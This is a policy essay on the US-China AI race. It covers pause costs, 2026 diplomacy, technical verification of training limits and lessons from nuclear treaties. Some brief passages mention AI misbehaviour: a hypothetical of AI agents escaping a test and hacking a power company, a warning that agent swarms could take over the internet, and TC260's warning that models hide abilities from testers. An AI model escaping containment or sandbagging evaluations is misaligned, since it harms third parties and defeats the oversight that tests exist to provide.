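Later work has questioned several of the model's assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that the model makes a disaster equally bad for every competitor. It also studies a remedy that the original lacks, in which developers promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits. This makes losing less painful, much as lower enmity would, and governments could promise to share the benefits of AI for the same reason.

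The original model also treats the race as a single decision, so nothing can go wrong along the way. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which careful developers pay extra and move more slowly, while careless ones risk a setback. Careless developers tend to win when the goal is near, because speed matters more, but a distant goal leaves more time for a setback to erase their advantage. If AI will transform the world within a few years, as some people expect, the pressure to neglect safety is strongest now.

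These models show which facts matter but don't establish them. For example, nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How large the American lead is

The United States probably leads China in AI models by months rather than years, although Trump says the country leads "by a lot". The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese developers can catch up quickly once they know something is possible. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, about four months later.

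The true gap could easily be larger than seven months, and it is harder to argue that it is much smaller. The seven-month figure is an average over past years, and it predates most of the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic. It also compares only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any that the American companies keep inside their laboratories. A developer can tune a model to do well on public tests, or train it on a competitor's outputs, and its scores may then overstate its ability in ordinary use.

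The lead in chips is longer. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". He was defending export controls, so his estimate is not neutral, but the controls have kept the best American chips out of China. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier. According to The Next Web, no H200s had reached US-approved buyers by the time Trump visited Beijing in May.

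Bessent said China had ordered few chips since then and attributed this to its effort to build its own supply. China may be accepting worse chips for now to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, so the small number of orders does not show that it has enough chips.

The United States is also well ahead in computing power. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the country had about 75 per cent of the capacity of the AI supercomputers the group could identify, and China had about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the identified machines made up no more than about a fifth of the world's total. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, though the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November.

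Chinese developers can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models because a company can concentrate its scarce chips on the one successful training run that a leading model needs. They also save computing power through clever engineering and by learning from other people's results. These methods may work less well if AI comes to do much of the research, because a laboratory would then have to run thousands of AI agents at once, along with their experiments, and a large stock of chips would be more useful. The American lead in models may then grow without any new policy.

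A lead can also disappear suddenly through theft. If someone stole an American model's parameters for China, China would have that model without the months of work that went into it. Better security at the laboratories would protect against this, and would be worth having whether or not anyone slows development.

### What a pause would cost

An American pause of P months leaves a lead of L − rP months, where L is the lead before the pause and r is the rival's speed during the pause as a share of its normal speed. The following results, in months, use an illustrative starting lead of seven months. A negative number means the rival is ahead.

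| Rival's speed (r) | 1-month pause | 6-month pause | 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (carries on as before) | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| 0.5 (slows by half) | 6.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 (stops too) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A country that limits its own AI development alone loses ground to any rival that keeps going, but how much it loses depends on the policy. A month of compulsory testing before each release would use up at most one month of a seven-month lead. Later tests need not add to that delay, because a company can train its next model while evaluators test the last one. If each training run had to wait for the previous test, the delays would add up, and a company that produced three models a year would lose three months a year.

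The rival's speed during a pause is uncertain. Chinese developers learn from American releases and published research, so an American pause would eventually leave them with less to copy. But a country seven months behind would first have about seven months of existing discoveries to work through. The speed r is therefore probably close to 1 until the rival catches up, and lower after that, because finding a new method is harder than repeating one that works. On these assumptions, China would catch up during a year's pause, but the table may overstate its lead after that.

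The same method applies to a slower pace. If American companies continue at a share q of their normal speed for T months, their remaining lead is L − (r − q)T. If they move at half speed and the rival moves at full speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. In that time the Americans would make seven months' worth of progress and gain seven extra months to work on safety.

Amodei wants a slowdown that stays within the American lead, but he also thinks that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is about seven months and China does not slow down too, the United States can gain only about seven months, which is less than he wants. According to Garekar, Amodei also warned in his essay that within six to 12 months AI might coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory could reach the same point only months after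 an American one, however careful the Americans had been.

If the United States and China start and end a pause together, the gap between their models stays the same, so mutual restraint of this kind would not reduce the leader's advantage. A shared ceiling on capability, however, would let the follower catch up. An American negotiator who wanted to keep the lead should therefore prefer limits on speed or duration to a fixed ceiling, while a Chinese negotiator might well prefer the ceiling.

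During a shared pause in training, Chinese engineers could still improve their chips and factories, where China has more catching up to do than in models. A two-year pause might therefore shrink the American lead in chips while leaving the lead in models unchanged. This is a better argument against a long mutual pause than the usual warning that China would overtake the United States. Negotiators could partly address this problem by leaving the export controls in place, but China would find such a treaty harder to accept because its officials already suspect that limits are meant to contain it.

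The same formula can account for cheating. Suppose both countries agree to stop for a year, but China secretly continues at a tenth of its normal speed because a larger effort would be hard to hide. The Americans would lose 1.2 months of their lead. If China could hide work at full speed for the whole year, it would finish five months ahead. If inspectors caught it after two months, the Americans would lose two months and could resume development. The harm from a violation therefore depends on how much work a country can hide and for how long.

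The formula assumes that progress is steady. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a rival that reaches that point a month early could be far ahead a year later, and even a small secret programme might be enough to reach it. This possibility is the best reason for American officials to fear a pause, but Chinese officials have an equally good reason to fear continuing without one, since the United States is currently closer to that point.

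### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The two governments have talked about AI several times in 2026, mostly on the sidelines of trade meetings. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, they discussed "standard guardrails" for AI. Neither said publicly what those would cover. The Next Web reported that officials were considering regular talks on AI risk, but the meeting produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

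Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Norway and Finland launched the September Call the next day. US officials announced plans for the AI incident hotline before Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The three write for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that also works on crisis communications between nuclear powers.

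The leaders' meetings ended on Friday 25 September, and the two governments then announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost identical, except that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence.

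Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

An incident channel would be useful even to two governments that intend to race. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. The security dilemma would then play out within hours, and a prompt, believable warning could stop those officials from retaliating. Bessent similarly said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

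The channel will work only if the two governments use it, and each has reasons to keep quiet about an accident, since a warning may reveal what its models can do or that a company has lost control of them. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

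Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The September signatories also want testing before release, so the Trump administration is willing to discuss with Beijing something it does not want the UN to require. Exchanging methods is much easier than accepting a duty to use them, but the two governments would still have to decide how much to show each other, since the tests most useful for safety may also reveal the most about a model's abilities.

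Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

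This appears to extend the understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and once to "major" military actions, and a drone's choice of a single target might fall under only the first. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. Until the two governments publish a common text, other countries cannot know what they agreed to.

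The competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also reported friction over the abrupt resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry calls the spying accusations a smear. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs would test the improvement in relations. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military AI.

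None of these talks has limited how fast either country develops AI, so they do little to reduce the advantage of racing alone. They could still make each government more confident that the other would keep a promise. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two sides may want to build trust by starting with farm trade, which he considered relatively easy compared with AI and chips.

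Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will have tariffs to settle as well as AI, and their trade truce expires on 10 January.

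## Whether compliance could be checked

A government that limits its own AI companies will want evidence that its rival has done the same. To provide that evidence, inspectors would have to find out who holds advanced chips and what large data centres are using them for. They would also have to check whether any training run had exceeded an agreed limit and whether each model had passed the required tests.

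*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written largely at the American research institute RAND, distinguishes a country's declared computing from its undeclared computing. Inspectors can check a declaration against records and machines. It is much harder to show that a country has declared everything, because inspectors who find no secret data centre may have looked in the wrong places.

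The UN has started to study verification. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board (a different body from the Scientific Panel) defines AI verification as the ability to confirm independently how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly.

### How big a forbidden training run would be

A treaty might prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip in ordinary use performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The table gives the same calculation for the range of limits found in draft treaties, assuming each chip draws a kilowatt of electricity.

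| Limit (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW |

Heron, the imaginary American model, is in the bottom row. Training it would use as much electricity as a small city, which no company could hide for long. A run in the top row would fit in an ordinary commercial building. The strictest limits are therefore the hardest to check, and whether anyone could verify a limit depends a great deal on where negotiators set it.

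### Registering the chips

A registry would track each advanced AI chip from the factory to the data centre and record its owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that this is feasible because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. None of the five is Chinese, so China might reasonably ask who would run the registry. China's own chip factories would also have to take part.

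Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. At the speed assumed above, a million chips could train Heron in 29 days. Those chips are surely scattered among many owners, but a million is a rough upper bound on how many somebody could be hiding.

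A registry can also go out of date when chips change hands. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that large-scale smuggling already undermines American export controls. One remedy is for chips to report their own location, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work. The chip exchanges messages with servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere.

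Simpler checks are closer to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres, and live walkthroughs directed by an auditor, as relatively established. It also suggests that governments could test such tools on export controls before a treaty relies on them. This makes technical sense but is diplomatically awkward, because China would first encounter the tools as a way of denying it chips.

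A chip registry reveals relatively little about any model, but it shows how much computing power each company and army has. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, expects that some governments will not want to register chips in military data centres. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

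Analysts can use satellites to look for data centres without anyone's permission, and the images reveal little beyond what is already visible from the sky. They mostly look for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look out of place on a fairly small building. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container that looks like any other.

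Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The test was small and used public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult.

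Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres if the utility cooperates. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, while most offices use far less after dark. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the utility's records. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

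According to the table, satellites and electricity records have a good chance of finding a run of 10²⁷ operations and a fair chance of finding one of 10²⁶, but are nearly useless against one of 10²⁴. A cheating government could use fewer chips for longer, but with 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days, which would give inspectors more time to find it.

### Letting inspectors in

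Governments could use inspection sooner than any other method. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as "currently deployable", though it needs a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, are not yet feasible.

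An inspector who visits can confirm that the declared chips are where the owner says they are, but cannot see what programs the chips are running. To find that out, the inspector needs records, measurements or access to the computer itself, and the owner then starts to worry about theft.

The worry is justified. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and a stolen model could wipe out the American lead. China also has secrets to protect, including how its engineers get so much out of worse chips and, possibly, where some of those chips came from. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this the transparency-security trade-off, because what a state must reveal to prove its compliance may also make it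 less secure.

Governments could choose inspectors with less reason to steal secrets. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a country with frontier laboratories might go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on their rivals. It proposes Australia, which has no such laboratories, as a contributor to a multilateral body, but admits that China would hardly see an American ally as neutral. Singapore or Switzerland might be easier for China to accept. But an inspector's nationality matters less if the inspector never handles the secrets, which is the goal of most technical research on verification.

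Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have examined and neither controls. A company would send it the encrypted records of a training run. Software that both sides had read in advance would check the records and release only the result, such as whether the run had stayed below the limit. It would be hard to build a computer that Washington and Beijing both trust, because nearly all the best chips are American designs. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. A chip that reports to foreign inspectors would give governments more reason for the same suspicion.

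### Checking what the chips computed

Much of this research goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory, recorded as a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from data that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check that the process described in the transcript produces the recorded snapshots.

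The scheme's attraction is that inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each of those chips holds an accurate record of the run, a random sample of 100 registered chips has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The scheme works only if the records are accurate, and Shavit wanted them to withstand government hackers. The paper presents the scheme as a set of research problems still to be solved, and warns that many chips already sold lack the security features it needs.

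Later researchers have put more emphasis on compute accounting, which means keeping records of what chips are used for. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days available in 100 days. If the owner can prove what 95 per cent of that time was used for, 500,000 chip-days remain unexplained. That is too little for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which needs 2.9 million chip-days, but more than enough for one of 10²⁴, which needs only 29,000. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the owner would therefore have to account for more than 99.7 per cent of the time. Unexplained chip-days at several data centres would also add up if a developer could combine them.

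Inspectors could check the accounts with devices outside the chips. This suits a suspicious government better because it does not have to trust the chips' maker. Baker and colleagues discuss network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. They expect that states could add versions of both to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting the tap on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world instead, where there are fewer lines to watch.

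Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that anyone could reliably tell from a chip's power use what it was doing if its owner was trying to deceive them. Recent experiments are more encouraging. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that an external meter can detect training hidden among permitted work, at least when the chips train in step with one another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a chip while it was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson then used only examples of permitted work to develop a program that flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the samples of prohibited training, including those disguised in five different ways.

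When training alternated with permitted work, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 29,000 chips would raise about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so a working system would have to combine many readings before reporting a violation. The method also fails if the operator secretly trains a model while making the reference recording, because the monitor then treats training as normal. Someone trustworthy has to be present for the recording, so these sensors would supplement inspectors rather than replace them.

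Another option is to make forbidden training impractical. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between them. The owner could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a frontier model. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so this method would expose fewer secrets than most.

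A treaty that paused all training would be easier to check, since inspectors would only have to confirm that chips were running approved models. In November Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) described a cryptographic method by which a company can commit to a particular model and then prove that each answer came from it. Anthropic says such proofs could help to verify pacing requirements. But a proof about one answer doesn't show what other chips are doing, so inspectors would still need the accounts. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns researchers against relying almost entirely on this approach. Limits on training are probably harder to check, but they would allow some training to continue, and governments may refuse a treaty that stops all of it.

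### Testing the right model

The September Call proposes mandatory testing before release, which is much easier to verify than a limit on training. A company cannot sell a model worldwide in secret, so inspectors can find it without searching for hidden chips. They still have to establish that the company tested the model it is selling, that nobody rigged the test and that the test measures something useful.

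A hash can show whether the model a company is running is the one that was tested. The evaluator records the tested model's hash, and the company later shows that the model on its servers has the same one. Anthropic's proofs could let customers check this for themselves. However, companies update their models constantly, and even a small change produces a new hash, so a treaty would have to say how much a company may change a model before it must test again.

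Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting both sides by running the test in a sealed part of the chip, where only code that both have approved can run. The evaluator never sees the model's parameters, and the developer need not see the questions. Some Nvidia chips already have this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a determined government. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss such methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

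The weakest point is the usefulness of the tests, which better cryptography will not fix. TC260 has warned that some models hide their abilities from testers. Inspectors under a treaty could then prove conclusively that Heron had passed a test that did not measure its abilities. Baker and colleagues likewise say that confirming compliance with a technical rule does not establish that the rule makes anyone safer.

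### The people who would know

A secret training run needs engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Of their six methods, Baker and colleagues call only whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready", because these need no new technology. Governments could set up a confidential channel to the inspectors, protect the people who use it and perhaps reward them. OpenAI's staff reportedly raised security concerns months before the July attack, so employees can know about a problem well before any inspector does.

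Whistleblowers can reveal almost any kind of violation, including a hidden site that satellites have missed or a falsified test. They could also reveal a company's legitimate secrets, so Baker and colleagues want reporting channels to be private and limited to violations of the agreement. Inspectors could also interview researchers. Barnett notes that few people can advance the frontier of AI, so others might notice if a government moved its best researchers into a secret project.

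How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An American engineer who reports one risks a career, while a Chinese engineer may risk prison and trouble for relatives. A treaty that relied mainly on whistleblowers would probably expose American cheating more often than Chinese cheating, and American negotiators would certainly point this out. AI may also make whistleblowing less effective, because fewer people will know about a secret laboratory's work if AI agents do most of it.

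### How long the preparations would take

Researchers broadly agree on which ways of checking compliance governments could use now and which they would have to develop. Inspections, whistleblower programmes and satellite searches could begin as soon as governments allowed them. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They said the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used.

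Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including fast technical progress and governments determined to protect their secrets. Baker and colleagues set no date. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but expected that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers made substantial progress.

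These estimates date from 2024 and 2025, before the experiments on power and current. Most come from people who want verification to work, although few of them exaggerate how well it works now. AI may speed up the research, but governments would still have to manufacture the devices and install them in hundreds of data centres. They would also have to let hostile experts try to break the devices, because American or Chinese officials would be foolish to rely on ones that only their inventors had attacked.

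The United States and China could do some of that work jointly. In November, Chinese, American and European scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries might develop tools that both trust. They concluded that the verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Neither government has adopted their ideas, but the paper covers China's side of the subject, which most earlier work left out.

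If a crisis forced governments to act before verification tools were ready, they could switch the chips off. Inspectors can check that a building has no power without learning anything about its models. Barnett describes this as a last resort, because it would also cut off hospitals, banks and laboratories that use existing models. Better verification would make a treaty safer and less disruptive, because the chips running those models could stay on.

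### Why a fixed limit weakens

A limit of 10²⁶ operations becomes less restrictive every year as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a run that takes 29,000 chips for 100 days would take about 9,600 chips a year later, slightly below the size at which satellites become unreliable. At the high end, it would take about 480.

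Efficiency gains also help developers who obey the rules. Under a limit of 10²⁶, nobody could legally train Heron today, since it needs ten times as much. A company could train an equally capable model within the limit after just over two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or after about seven months if it improved sixtyfold a year.

Developers also spend more computing power after the main training run than they used to. They train the model further to reason or use tools, and they let the finished model work longer on each question. A rule that counts only the original run leaves out both. Negotiators could fairly easily count the further training towards the limit, but counting the computing a model uses to answer questions is harder because it would mean monitoring ordinary commercial use. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only after a lot of this computing,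 it may still need a large data centre that inspectors already monitor.

Treaty members could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller sites. They could also restrict research into more efficient training, as MIRI's draft treaty would. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might train a model together, so exempting smaller data centres becomes risky as that technique improves. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks, because registered chips remain easy to watch however low the limit goes.

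A limit based on what a model can do would not become outdated the way a computing limit would, but inspectors could apply it only after training. A workable treaty would probably use both, with a computing limit to decide which projects to inspect and tests of the model to decide what happens next.

### Software and missiles

An obvious objection is that AI models are harder to monitor than missiles, which show up in photographs. A model is a file that anyone with access can copy, encrypt and send abroad in hours. Shavit acknowledges that once someone had trained a forbidden model, people could copy it undetected. Barnett adds that a country could not prove it had deleted such a model, even if it had.

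Supporters of verification reply that inspectors would look for the data centers that train models, not for software. Training a frontier model still takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, in buildings that use as much power as a town. In some ways these buildings are easier to find than a mobile missile, which a crew can hide in a forest.

The reply is convincing for the largest models. A country that secretly kept 10,000 chips, about as many as it could hope to conceal from satellites without special effort, would need nearly eight years to train Heron at today's efficiency. With 100,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide, it would need 290 days. Inspectors can make cheating unattractive without finding every hidden chip if they keep the hidden share small enough that a cheat cannot gain much before someone notices.

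The reply is much weaker for smaller models, and it weakens further as efficiency improves. It also fails once anyone has finished training a dangerous model, because, as Barnett notes, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. States that signed a treaty before then would have to monitor some hundreds of large buildings, whereas afterwards they would have to monitor every machine that could run the model.

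## What earlier treaties between rivals show

In 1946 the United States offered to hand over its nuclear weapons programme to an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. The two governments argued about inspectors, secrecy and the American lead, much as Washington and Beijing might argue about AI. Later treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate handled these problems differently, and some worked much better than others.

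### The Baruch Plan and the question of who goes first

In December 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted the first detailed American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the consultants thought inspections alone would never be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. It would spread the plants among many countries, so that no country would gain much by seizing the nearest ones if the arrangement collapsed.

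President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once a control system was in "effective operation". Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

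Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Security Council would oversee compliance, with the Soviet veto intact, and each state would punish violators under its own laws.

Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Under Baruch's plan, the authority would begin by surveying uranium supplies, so the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that America was asking the Soviets "to reveal her only two cards immediately", meaning their uranium reserves and their scientific progress. Washington would then decide whether to continue.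 Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have quit early while giving up little.

Gromyko made the same complaint to the Security Council in February 1947, calling the plan one-sided and saying it aimed to secure a monopoly for one country (*Security Council Official Records*, 1947). By then the plan had effectively failed. The Commission had approved it in late December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviets were set to veto it in the Security Council.

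A fairer sequence would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and documents from his personal archive, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that he wanted an alternative that looked reasonable more than he wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. By mid-1946 the Americans were also negotiating mainly for propaganda.

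American officials overestimated their lead as well. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, described Soviet industry compared with American as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. Policymakers who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to trade it away, and Trump's claim to lead China "by a lot" encourages the same complacency.

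Any AI treaty that began with a registry of chips would face the same problem of sequence. If American export controls stayed in place while China declared its chips, Chinese officials could fairly say that China was making the first concession. Negotiators could reduce the risk by splitting the bargain into small matched steps. If each side delivers a tenth of its promises at a time, the side that moves first has given up at most a tenth of what it promised if the other quits. This works for chips and inspections, which negotiators can divide up, but less well for secrets, since a single visit may reveal the most valuable one.

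### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the price of restraint

The next big attempt, a more modest one, came in 1953, when President Eisenhower offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The speech led to the founding of the IAEA four years later. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the agency as a weaker version of the authority in the Baruch Plan. The IAEA regulates nuclear material but does not own the mines.

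The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970 (text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and under Article III they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

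Washington and Moscow could agree on the treaty because it did not require either to disarm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Hatz (2025), includes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons. Both then preferred a world with few nuclear states. The Soviet Union had gained nothing from protecting an American monopoly in 1946, but by 1968 it had its own privileged position as a nuclear state to protect.

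Other governments needed more persuading. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that their nuclear companies would face burdens their American competitors did not. The United States and Britain therefore offered to open their civilian plants to the IAEA, and the treaty's preamble endorsed using instruments at "certain strategic points", which would reveal less than inspectors roaming a factory. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. South Africa did not join until 1991. By then it had withdrawn its troops from the war in Angola and dismantled the six bombs it had secretly built, and it wanted to end its isolation. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* cites South Africa as the example of a state disarming in order to join.

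Nuclear safeguards inspectors measure and seal the material a state has declared and compare the amounts with its records. They aim to notice in time if about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. For two decades inspectors concentrated on declared material. Iraq, then in good standing, exploited this to run a large secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. States then negotiated the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agency that audited only declared data centres would likewise miss undeclared ones.

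President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. Alliances and American pressure deserve some of the credit, but few treaties have as good a record as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There are serious exceptions, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Article X of the treaty allows a party to leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

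The technology that the bargain offers can also defeat its purpose. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI may be easier to share safely, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can later cut off a foreign ministry's access, although it cannot recall a model once the ministry has downloaded the parameters.

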